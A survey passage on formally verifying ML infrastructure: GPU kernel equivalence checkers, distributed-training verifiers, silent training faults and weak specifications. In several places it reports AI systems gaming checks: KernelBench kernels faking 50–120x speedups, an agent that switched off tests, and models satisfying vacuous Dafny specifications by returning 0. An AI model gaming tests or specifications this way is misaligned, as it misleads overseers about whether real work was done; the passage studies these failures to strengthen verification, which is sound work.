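Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe Volta, a tool that compares a fast kernel with a slow one. Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output is a formula in terms of the inputs. Take softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores, a simple kernel computes the first weight as

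$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}}.$$

FlashAttention, a widely used fast version of attention, subtracts the largest score $M$ from the others:

$$\frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by $e^M$ turns the second formula into the first, so they agree for every input. Real kernels produce far longer formulas. To compare them, Volta rearranges the question into whether a sum of the form

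$$p_1e^{h_1}+p_2e^{h_2}+\dots+p_me^{h_m}$$

is always zero. Here the $p_i$ and $h_i$ are polynomials in the inputs, and the $h_i$ are all different and have no constant term. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this happens only if every $p_i$ is zero, so Volta just has to see whether all the terms cancel.

Volta runs the threads in one fixed order and records which memory cells each thread has used since it last synchronised with the others. If two uses conflict, Volta reports a race; otherwise, a theorem guarantees that any other order would give the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues checked the main step of that theorem in Agda, a proof assistant.

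Given seven versions of a summation kernel from an NVIDIA tutorial, Volta found the first four equivalent and rejected the last three because of races. It also verified matrix multiplications, several versions of FlashAttention and an AI-written convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. No comparison took more than three minutes.

Volta is this fast because it accepts only kernels whose array sizes are fixed and whose data doesn't affect which branch a thread takes or which memory cells it uses. This rules out kernels that select the few largest values from a list, which some language models need to decide which parts of the network handle each word. Driscoll and colleagues also compared only the first block of each kernel, assuming that the other blocks behave alike. Volta doesn't produce a proof that a separate program can check, so people have to trust Volta itself, and its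 result alone would not satisfy a strict proof requirement.

### Annotating kernels for a verifier

ProofWright uses an AI agent to add annotations to a kernel for VerCors, an automated verifier for parallel programs. The annotations give each thread permissions for particular memory cells. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a cell and any fraction above zero to read it, and VerCors checks that the permissions for a cell never add up to more than 1. No thread can therefore read or write a cell while another thread is writing to it.

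Chatterjee and colleagues tested ProofWright on 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for KernelBench, a benchmark in which models turn PyTorch programs into kernels. ProofWright proved 74 of them free of races and illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. It also proved that the results were correct for only 14, all of them simple kernels in which each thread produces one output.

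The weak point is the translation of the specification into annotations, which a language model does and people had to check by hand. The paper's example is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and can be written as $(x+|x|)/2$. In the printed code, both the kernel and its annotation compute $x+|x|/2$, which turns 2 into 3. The missing brackets may just be a slip in the write-up, but VerCors could not have caught the mistake, because it checks the kernel against the annotation and the two match.

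### How LARK proves a kernel

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) set the statement and assumptions of the theorem about a kernel before the kernel arrives, so AI agents can't choose them. Lean then checks every proof the agents write. One example is a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices. It copies a strip of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the strips, adds the results to running totals, and repeats this for the next strips.

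The machine model is written in Lean and describes the GPU's state, including its memories and each thread's registers and position in the program. Reasoning about every possible interleaving of thousands of threads would be impractical, so the model runs threads one after another between barriers. It treats undefined behaviour, such as reading a cell that has no value, as a fault, and a kernel that can fault cannot be proved correct.

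**The meaning of each operation.** For every supported instruction, another definition specifies how it changes the machine's state. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third. The developers compared these definitions with a real GPU on random inputs and found that one gave $e^x$ for an instruction that computes $2^x$.

A fixed program, not an AI, then translates the kernel into Lean. It converts the translation back into text, which must match the original kernel byte for byte. It rejects any kernel with an unsupported instruction.

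**Freedom from races.** Let $W(u)$ and $R(u)$ be the cells that thread $u$ writes and reads between two barriers. For every two different threads $u$ and $v$, LARK requires a proof that

$$W(u)\cap W(v)=\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad W(u)\cap R(v)=\varnothing.$$

In words, no thread reads or writes a cell that another thread writes. This justifies running the threads one at a time in the model. If the matrix kernel lacked the barrier at the end of each round, one thread could load a new strip over an old one that another thread was still reading. The kernel might pass every test on a GPU that runs the threads in a safe order, but the proof would fail, and the counterexample would show two threads using the same cell.

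**Splitting the kernel into segments.** The translated kernel, $F$, is a long run of instructions and jumps, with no obvious loop for a proof by induction. An agent reorganises it into a second version, $G$, made up of segments and loops. Lean must then accept a proof that $F(\sigma)=G(\sigma)$ for every permitted starting state $\sigma$, so a bad split wastes effort but can't lead to a false theorem.

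**Proving each segment.** Agents next prove what each segment leaves in memory. For the matrix kernel, the body of the loop adds 16 products to each running total. By induction, after $j$ rounds the total for row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{16j} A_{rk}B_{kc}.$$

After 16 rounds this covers all 256 products, and the total is the correct entry of the matrix product.

**Composing the results.** Write $K(\sigma)$ for the final state when all the threads run in parallel, $\text{Out}$ for the output stored in memory, and $S(x)$ for the result that the PyTorch specification gives for input $x$. The three proofs combine into

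$$\text{Out}(K(\sigma))=\text{Out}(F(\sigma))=\text{Out}(G(\sigma))=S(x).$$

The first equality follows from the absence of races, by a known theorem about parallel programs that the developers rely on but did not prove in Lean. They also have to trust the Lean version of the PyTorch specification, which agents helped write and the developers have only tested.

On KernelCraft, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks, the model GLM 5.3 verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels written in PTX, an assembly-like language for NVIDIA GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combine several operations, including FlashAttention. LARK rejected all 42 kernels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately broken. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per verified single-operation kernel, compared with an average of $1.35 for the contest theorems described earlier. Lean's checks during Opus 5.5's proof search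 took 6 to 8 minutes per kernel.

The developers also tried ten kernels from popular open-source projects. LARK verified nine and found a data race in the tenth, a softmax kernel. The race is harmless because the thread discards the value it reads, but LARK rejects all data races. The proofs don't quite cover the code that the projects ship, because nine of the ten kernels tested behaved differently from the originals in at least one way. One lacked the step that unpacks compressed weights.

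Verified kernels can be fast. Of the 14 PTX kernels that had counterparts in vendors' libraries, 11 were faster than the best counterpart. But LARK doesn't support asynchronous copying and some other features of recent GPUs. NVIDIA's library uses these features to multiply batches of matrices, and was 1.3 times as fast as the verified kernel at that task. A laboratory that accepted only LARK's proofs would have to give up some of its most heavily optimised code.

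### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1$$

Fast kernels often reorder sums so that many threads can each add up a part. Their outputs rarely match the reference exactly, so testers have to allow some tolerance, which hides bugs if it is too loose and rejects good kernels if it is too tight. Volta and LARK avoid this problem by treating numbers as exact. Both calculations above then equal 1, and a proof can show that they are equivalent.

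Such a proof can also pass a kernel that fails in use. For example, a kernel might add 100,000,000 to every input and then subtract it. With exact numbers this changes nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it turns every input between −4 and 4 into 0. A more likely mistake involves softmax. Because $e^{100}$ is too large for 32 bits, the GPU stores it as infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number". FlashAttention avoids this by subtracting the largest score before exponentiating. If an AI-written kernel omitted this step, a proof with exact numbers would still find it equivalent to a reference that included it, but the kernel would fail on a score of 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair each LARK proof with an ordinary numerical test.

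In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) reason about 32-bit arithmetic directly. An AI agent writes the kernel, and fixed programs translate both the kernel and its PyTorch specification into Lean. A proof must show that the two give the same 32-bit result for every input. VerCors separately checks the kernel for races and illegal memory accesses.

Exponentials complicate these proofs because different hardware may round them differently. Browne and colleagues leave the exponential function undefined in Lean, so the proof can assume nothing about it. The proof succeeds if the kernel applies that function to the same values as the specification does. It holds however the hardware computes exponentials, as long as both programs use the same function. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster approximate exponential in one kernel, the proof failed and the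 model switched back.

Each model had up to five attempts at each of 30 KernelBench problems. Claude Opus 5 completed the equivalence proof for all 30, the VerCors proof for 23, and both for 22. GPT-5.6 Terra completed both for 11. The runs took 9 and 14 hours, or about 18 and 28 minutes per problem, and needed no GPU. Some rejected kernels had faults that a proof with exact numbers can't detect. In all five attempts at softmax, GPT-5.6 Terra used a maximum function that ignores "not a number" values, while the specification passes them on. This could matter in training, where such a value is often the first sign that a run has gone wrong.

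These proofs also have a larger trusted base than LARK's. Browne and colleagues trust the solver's answers and an unverified program that turns parallel kernels into sequential Lean code.

Requiring the same 32-bit result also rules out most reordering. If the reference computed the 0 in the example above, a kernel that returned the true answer, 1, would fail. Driscoll and colleagues chose exact numbers for Volta because a floating-point checker would probably reject many heavily optimised kernels. A compromise would be to prove that the rounding error stays below some limit, but they object that the worst case for reordered sums on contrived inputs is so large that the limit would be of little use.

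*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) combines proof with testing. An agent rewrites the fast kernel and the reference as simpler programs with little parallelism, and each must match its original bit for bit in tests. Agents then prove that the two simpler programs perform the same computation in exact arithmetic. To find races in the original kernel, RESOLVE delays some of its memory accesses and checks whether the output changes. Testing an AI-written KernelBench kernel this way took a median of 88 seconds.

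This method can handle GPU features that the verifier doesn't support. It found faults in two AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's usual tests. It also found four unreported problems in "mega-kernels", each of which runs an entire model in one launch. However, testing is the only evidence that the proof applies to the kernel that runs. A laboratory would have to decide whether its proof requirement allows this, though it may have no better option for the fastest kernels.

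### Rewrites made by compilers

Machine-learning compilers such as Google's XLA also produce fast GPU code. They apply hundreds of rewrite rules, each of which replaces a group of operations with a more efficient equivalent. A wrong rule can corrupt any program the compiler applies it to, but people need to prove each rule correct only once.

The rules should hold for arrays of any size with any number of dimensions, and checking small cases can mislead. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, give an example. One side of the rule keeps the first half of an array along each dimension, rounding up, and the other keeps every second element. Both then set to zero every element whose positions are all at least 1, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 3, both sides give 1, 0. For a 3 × 3 matrix containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order, they give

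$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\4&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\7&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

So the rule is valid in one dimension but not in two. For each rule, TensorRight calculates how many dimensions it must check to prove the rule for any number of dimensions. A solver then checks those cases, treating the sizes as unknowns. Arora and colleagues took 175 rules from one part of XLA. They could express 121 in TensorRight's language and proved 115 of them, almost all within a second each. For one rule, XLA's programmers had excluded a complicated case with the comment "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general version of the rule that includes this case.

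The proofs cover the rules as Arora and colleagues restated them, but not the XLA code that applies them. By contrast, the proof of a self-compiling verified compiler covers the whole translation. Another approach is to check a compiler's output each time it runs. Driscoll and colleagues used Volta to do this for matrix multiplications produced by the TileLang compiler, and their results don't depend on TileLang being correct.

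### Hardware and vendor tools

Volta and LARK's proofs stop at PTX, the lowest level that NVIDIA documents. NVIDIA's software then translates PTX into the instructions the GPU runs. These instructions are largely undocumented and differ between generations of hardware, so outsiders would find it very hard to prove the translation correct. Vendor libraries such as cuBLAS come without source code, so a kernel proof doesn't cover operations that a program hands to them. Matrix arithmetic mostly runs on circuits called tensor cores, which use their own precision and order of addition. LARK's definitions of these operations rest on measurements with random inputs, which can't prove that the definitions are correct for every input.

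Hardware can also hide a programmer's mistakes. While verifying the AI-written convolution, Driscoll and colleagues found that 64 threads could read from an array of 48 cells without any visible problem. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the extra reads returned zeros, and NVIDIA's checking tool could miss them. Volta reports an error because nothing guarantees that future GPUs will behave the same way, so a proof based on the documented rules should stay valid longer than a test on today's hardware. The three tutorial kernels Volta rejected had a similar fault, since they relied on threads moving in step, which NVIDIA later stopped guaranteeing.

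### What kernel proofs contribute to safety

Within these assumptions, an equivalence proof rules out wrong results for every input. This excludes kernels that misbehave on only one particular input, which tests would almost certainly miss. It also makes speedups harder to fake, because a kernel that skips the calculation can't pass the proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier researchers found KernelBench kernels that had exploited the tests to record false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the affected tasks, the overall reported speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

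Proving equivalence doesn't guarantee that a kernel won't overwrite other data. LARK models memory as unlimited, so a kernel could write outside its own arrays and still pass. A laboratory worried about tampering should therefore also require a proof of memory safety, such as the one VerCors provides. Memory safety may be harder to prove than equivalence, since Browne and colleagues proved equivalence for all 30 of Opus 5's kernels but memory safety and freedom from races for only 23.

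These proofs don't constrain what a model learns. A proved kernel gives the same results as the slow PyTorch program, apart from rounding, so a reward that teaches an agent to switch off tests would probably do so with either. Each proof also covers a single kernel on one GPU, while a large training run splits the model across many machines.

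## Proving training systems, and the parts of the pipeline that lack a specification

Even if every kernel is correct, a training run can fail because its GPUs combine their results wrongly. The largest models need thousands of GPUs, and engineers usually divide the work in several ways at once. With data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and trains on different examples. The groups then combine their gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Tensor parallelism splits a single operation, such as a large matrix multiplication, across GPUs. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the next GPU.

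### Equivalence with the unsplit model

Two GPUs can split the work of computing a single output, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with each computing one of the products. An operation called all-reduce then adds the products and gives both GPUs the total. If the products are 6 and 4, both GPUs should continue with 10. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, one continues with 6 and the other with 4. The program doesn't crash, because a partial result has the same shape as a complete one.

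Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, define what it means to split a model correctly. Let $t(x)$ be any array of numbers that the unsplit model computes from input $x$, and let $t_1(x), \dots, t_n(x)$ be the corresponding pieces on the different GPUs. The two versions are equivalent if, for every such array and every input,

$$t(x) = t_1(x) \oplus t_2(x) \oplus \dots \oplus t_n(x).$$

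The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the operation that should reassemble the pieces: adding them, joining them end to end or, if they are copies, using any one of them.

Tests are poor at checking this. As with kernels, adding numbers in a different order causes small differences that can hide a real mistake. A model with hundreds of billions of weights is also too large to run on one GPU to get the right answer for comparison.

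TrainVerify, Lu and colleagues' tool, turns both versions into graphs of operations that cover a whole training step. Like Volta, it works with symbols instead of numbers, and it uses a solver to prove that the results match. To make this manageable, it cuts the graphs into stages and checks each one separately, since the full graphs are equivalent if every pair of matching stages is. It also shrinks the arrays. Every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different inputs, and Lu and colleagues prove that if the two versions agree on suitably small arrays, they also agree at full size.

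TrainVerify took 8 hours on one 32-core machine to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs. A plan for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, took 9 hours. That is a short delay for a run that may last weeks. TrainVerify also rejected all 14 faulty plans that Lu and colleagues recreated from real bugs, each within a minute. Among the new faults it found, one was in a training framework's example code, which divided long texts between GPUs without dividing the position information to match, so the model would have treated the start of each piece as the start of a text.

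*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster tool called Scalify. It puts both graphs into one data structure and applies rewrite rules, grouping any expressions that a rule shows to be equal. If the graphs' final outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Language models repeat nearly the same layer many times, so Scalify analyses a layer once and reuses the result. It verified Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes 37 seconds and Mixtral 8x22B in 3 minutes 1 second, on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. It caught 17 of 19 recreated bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software.

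The two running times aren't comparable, though. Scalify checked graphs for running a finished model on 32 processor cores, and those graphs contain no gradients or weight updates. Zulkifli and colleagues expect the method to work for training too, but only TrainVerify has been shown to do so. Scalify can also fail to verify a correct graph.

Both tools take the unsplit model as the specification, so neither would detect a mistake that appears in both the unsplit and split versions. They also leave out timing. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) describes a data race in which a shared counter loses one of two updates, so the program may never detect that training has converged. TrainVerify doesn't cover rounding, kernels or communication software either. If engineers approximate the original model to save time, TrainVerify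 can substitute the exact calculation before comparing, but the proof then doesn't cover the approximation that will run.

As with Volta, a positive result from TrainVerify or Scalify would not meet a strict proof requirement, because people have to trust about 6,000 lines of Python and a solver for TrainVerify, and hand-written rewrite rules for Scalify. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof in Lean for one part of the training step, backpropagation, which is the standard way to compute gradients. The proof shows that backpropagation gives the true derivative for every graph the system supports, provided the rule for each individual operation is right. It uses exact numbers and does not cover the GPU code that would run the calculation.

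### Two implementations of one model

Errors can also arise when a pipeline trains a model with one library and runs it with another. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares Hugging Face's Transformers library with vLLM, which runs models faster. The paper's tool, Emerge, gives both programs the same inputs and looks for intermediate values that nearly match. A match suggests a rule, for example that two operations give the same result if one first swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. A solver then tries to prove the rule. If the code is too opaque for that, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs.

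Emerge found five correct pairs of programs equivalent in 11 to 350 seconds, the largest with 12 billion parameters. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems. For instance, vLLM lacked an adjustment that the first Qwen model makes for long texts, so the two programs disagreed only when the text exceeded a certain length.

The solver proved 64 of the 86 rules that Emerge needed for the five pairs, and the other 22 passed random tests. Those 22 include the rules for attention, which all these models depend on, so the overall result is strong evidence but not a proof. Zhan and colleagues also note that Emerge covers only the parts of a program that its inputs exercise. It missed two of the known bugs for that reason.

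### Faults that a falling loss hides

Engineers usually monitor a training run by its loss, a measure of error that should fall as the model learns. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check the rest of the process. In September and October 2026, they used it to find 61 problems in five newly released models and three training frameworks. Thirty-two were silent, meaning the run continued without raising an error while the loss fell.

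In one case, the code that prepares conversations for GLM-5.3-Flash left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so training never taught the model to stop. A proof that the split and unsplit versions of training are equivalent would still have passed, because both would have used the same faulty data.

Another fault came from rounding. To save memory, one setup stored weights in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At the learning rate used, a typical update would change a weight by only about 0.000005, so the result rounded back to the old value. In the test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would have missed this fault too.

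The loading code for gpt-oss-20b swapped rows and columns in matrices in all 32 experts, the sub-networks that divide the model's work. The matrices are square, so no shape check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell, and the run passed every stability check. By contrast, TrainVerify is designed to catch faults like the one in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where some weights received eight times the correct gradient because the code summed the gradients across eight GPUs twice.

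Plumbline compares each part of training with a reference that the code under test didn't produce. Before loading a model, it fills every weight with "not a number", so any weight that the loader skips will show. To check the export code, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, after which the exported weights must equal the originals exactly. For gradients, it computes the relative difference

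$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

between the framework's gradient $g$ and the reference $g_{\text{ref}}$, and reports a fault if $s$ is more than four times the measured noise. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, sound training reached up to 3.44 times the noise and the faults they detected started at 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and a smaller fault could pass.

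Comparisons of this kind were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, and checks on whole runs were the first to find only one. This is a good reason to put effort into ordinary checks, which caught faults that equivalence proofs would miss.

Some of these checks would also make good specifications. If a run stops and resumes, it should continue from where it was:

$$\text{load}(\text{save}(s)) = s \quad \text{for every training state } s.$$

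Plumbline compared saved and restored states and found that, in one setup, the optimiser's step count didn't carry over after a restart. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. A proof would cover every possible state, not only those compared.

Sometimes agents write the whole training framework. *ForgeTrain* (2026) first requires an agent's framework to match a trusted one bit for bit. Later, the agent may reorder sums and merge operations for speed, and its framework only has to train models as well as the trusted one does. This looser standard is hard to avoid because many of these optimisations change the rounding, but it applies at the stage when the agent is making its most aggressive changes.

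### Data, rewards and evaluations

For training systems, an older or slower program can often serve as the specification. Data selection has no such reference. If $D$ is the set of passages in the training data and $T$ is the set of test questions, a proof can establish that

$$D \cap T = \varnothing,$$

so no passage is identical to a test question. The filter that ensures this is a few lines of ordinary code. But "What is 7 × 8?" and "Multiply eight by seven" don't match, and nobody has a formal definition of a passage that gives away an answer. A definition that was too broad would exclude the multiplication table, from which a model ought to learn. The larger goal, data that makes a model capable and honest, is even further from a specification.

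*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that tie a training run to the data and rules its operator declared. They are narrower than the proofs discussed so far, covering one particular run rather than every possible input. Someone still has to establish separately that the declaration is accurate.

A proof could show that a reward function gives the agent 1 only if every test ran and passed, so a crashed test can't count as a success. The code that adds up rewards over a series of actions could also be proved correct, and George and colleagues have written Lean definitions of several standard quantities of this kind. But the behaviour with the highest reward may not be the behaviour people want, as the agent that switched off tests showed, and nobody can formally state what people want.

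Evaluation code should count every task exactly once. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and crashes on the other 20. The correct score is 60%, but a script that drops crashed tasks reports 75%. If a new version of the model crashes more often than the old one, this mistake could make it look better when it is worse. A short proof that the script counts every task once would rule this out, though no proof can show that the 100 tasks were the right ones to choose.

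### Hyperparameters and research ideas

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In very simple cases, a proof can show that a setting works. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}Lx^2$, where $x$ is the only weight and $L$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Its slope is $Lx$, so one update with learning rate $h$ gives

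$$x_{\text{new}} = x - hLx = (1-hL)\,x.$$

Repeated updates bring $x$ to the minimum at zero from any starting point exactly when the learning rate $h$ satisfies $0 < h < 2/L$. If $h$ is $2/L$ or larger, each update overshoots zero by at least as much as the last.

*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) goes much further with the help of AI agents. Numerical software searches for the best step sizes, a language model proposes a formula and a proof, and Lean checks the result. One of the paper's theorems covers every smooth convex function (roughly, one shaped like a bowl). After $N$ steps, the square of the remaining slope is at most a constant divided by $(N+1)^4$, so doubling the number of steps lowers this bound about sixteenfold.

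The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Laboratories want the settings that produce the best model for a given amount of computing, and they search for them by trial and error. To state that goal formally, they would have to define "best", which raises the problem of evaluation again.

Similarly, a proof can cover only part of a research idea. For the more efficient form of attention proposed at the start of the pipeline, a proof can establish how much computation is saved. Ordinary attention takes about $n^2$ comparisons for a text of $n$ words. If each word is compared with only 1,000 others, a text of 100,000 words needs 100 million comparisons instead of 10 billion. But the proof can't show how much worse the model performs without the other comparisons.

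*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proposes that suitable theoretical results in machine learning, particularly those about simple models, should come with Lean proofs, and it includes such proofs for two of its own theorems. This rule would be useful for agents that write mathematical arguments, because it would catch false steps. But a proof about a simple model wouldn't show that a large model behaves the same way, and laboratories usually want to know whether an idea improves a large model.

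### Learned weights

Neural-network verification tries to prove something about a trained network itself. For a network $f$ and a set of inputs $X$, the aim is to show that

$$\psi(f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $\psi$ is a condition on the output. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. They take an input $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a handwritten 7, and try to prove that every input within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it gets the same answer.

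*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how tools carry upper and lower bounds through a network, layer by layer. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2, so the simplest method gives bounds of −4 and 4 for $y_1 + y_2$. But the sum equals $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. If the bounds are too loose, a tool may fail to prove a true property.

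Better methods track how the values depend on each other, which takes far more memory. A tool can also divide the inputs into smaller regions and try again, but the number of regions may grow exponentially. For one common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights by splitting the work across two GPUs, but the network had only one hidden layer. They report a complete proof for a much smaller network, an image classifier for CIFAR-100, which is a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are difficult to verify even at small sizes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), most tools returned no result on many of the vision transformer problems.

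Even fewer problems can be verified if Lean has to check the results. George and colleagues obtained Lean-checked results for 6 of 30 robustness problems involving handwritten digits. An outside tool reported results for 13, but Lean would have to replay them before they counted as Lean-checked.

Proving local robustness would not prove that a model has safe aims, even with a much faster verifier. Local robustness means that the model's answer stays the same near a particular input, even if that answer is harmful. For example, a model that gave dangerous instructions however a user phrased the request would be very robust.

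The region covered by the proof is also tiny compared with what a language model may encounter. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 100 million variants that differ in one token, out of $10^{5{,}000}$ possible prompts of that length. An agent also acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it sees next.

A proof about all inputs would still need a suitable condition $\psi$. Engineers can write one in terms of physical quantities for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often verify. For an agent that plans research, the condition would have to separate harmful plans from harmless ones, and nobody has a formula for that. A laboratory could state simpler conditions, such as never revealing a particular password in plain text, but those would be easier to enforce with a formally verified filter on the model's output than with a proof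 about its weights.

The table sets out how far proof can reach at each stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | Provable property | Best demonstration | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea | A theorem about a simple model is true | Lean proofs in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* | Whether the idea improves a large model |
| GPU kernels | A fast kernel matches a slow reference | LARK's Lean proofs, in exact arithmetic | Rounding, and the hardware's behaviour |
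| Data selection | No passage is identical to a test question | Simple enough for a short proof | Whether the data gives away answers or teaches the right things |
| Hyperparameters | A method converges on convex functions | Kim and colleagues, in Lean | Which settings suit a neural network |
| Splitting the model | The split model matches the unsplit one | Lu and colleagues, up to 671 billion parameters | The unsplit model, rounding, timing and communication software |
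| Gradients | Backpropagation gives the true derivative | George and colleagues, in Lean | Rounding and the GPU code |
| Reward function | The code computes the stated formula | Lean definitions by George and colleagues, which a proof could use | Whether the formula rewards what people want |
| Learned weights | The answer stays the same in a small region of inputs | Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for an image classifier | The model's aims, and its behaviour elsewhere |
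| Evaluation | Every task counts exactly once | Simple enough for a short proof | Whether the tasks measure anything useful |
| Isolation | One program can't read or change another's data | The proofs of seL4 | Hardware, timing channels and GPUs' direct access to memory |
| Adoption | Only a tested and approved version goes into use | Cedar's Lean proofs, for the related problem of access rules | Whether people were right to approve it |

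## How proved code can still be wrong

A kernel or training system often comes with a slower reference program that can serve as its specification. For most other code, somebody has to write the specification, and it may not match what people want. Because of this mismatch, called the specification gap, a program can be wrong even if its proof is correct.

The full specification of `largest` requires the result $r$ to be in the list and no element to exceed it. If the specification requires only that $r \ge 0$, a program that ignores the list and returns 0 has a valid proof. So does the careless version that starts with `best = 0`, which returns 0 for −5 and −2. The correct function returns −2 for that list, so it has no proof and a proof requirement would reject it.

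| Condition on the result | Results allowed for the list 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|
| It is at least 0 | 0 and every larger integer |
| No element exceeds it | 7 and every larger integer |
| It is in the list | 3, 5 and 7 |
| It is in the list and no element exceeds it | 7 |

A specification can have faulty preconditions, which limit a program's inputs, as well as faulty postconditions, which constrain its result. If no input satisfies the preconditions, every program meets the specification. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45. The system declared $x$ to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, the false claim became provable.

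### Three questions about a proof

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues argue that the word "verified" covers three separate questions. Did the verifier accept the program? Does the proof refer to a specification written separately from the code? Does that specification capture what the user asked for?

To study the first two, they reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that used a definition from the separate specification. On two harder benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and the share with a postcondition that used such a definition stayed below 3%.

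Dafny had proved little more than that the programs with no postcondition were well formed and would finish. A likely reason for the missing postconditions is that the prompt's worked example had sample inputs and outputs but no postcondition. Dafny assumes that such samples hold instead of proving them. Most of the code was probably fine, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs are not evidence of that.

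Vempaty and colleagues caution that a proof with a missing reference isn't necessarily empty. Their check rejects a meaningful postcondition, such as "the result is twice the input", if it is written directly beside the code, and it accepts a named condition that is always true. So the 1.9% partly reflects how the programs are organised. It is more worrying that almost 95% of them have no postcondition at all.

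Their own pipeline rejects programs that fail the reference check, so every proof it produces is tied to a named specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. These failures could come from weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests.

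Of the 1,316 VeriContest samples that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification, which include testing whether it rejects wrong answers. In the other 59%, the code was probably right, but the proof would do little to catch errors if an agent later changed the code.

### When the verifier supplies the reward

Weak specifications can do more harm when a model trains on them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis, describes training a small open model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the model's program, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 if the model changed the preconditions or postconditions or told Dafny to skip the proof. On 265 problems outside the training set, the average reward rose from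 0.022 to 0.581.

Tan then looked at some of the programs. A problem called Cowbell Packing required only that the answer be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. This program is correct, but the model could write it without learning to solve the problem. In both cases the model broke no rule and, like the agent that learned to switch off tests, did what earned the reward.

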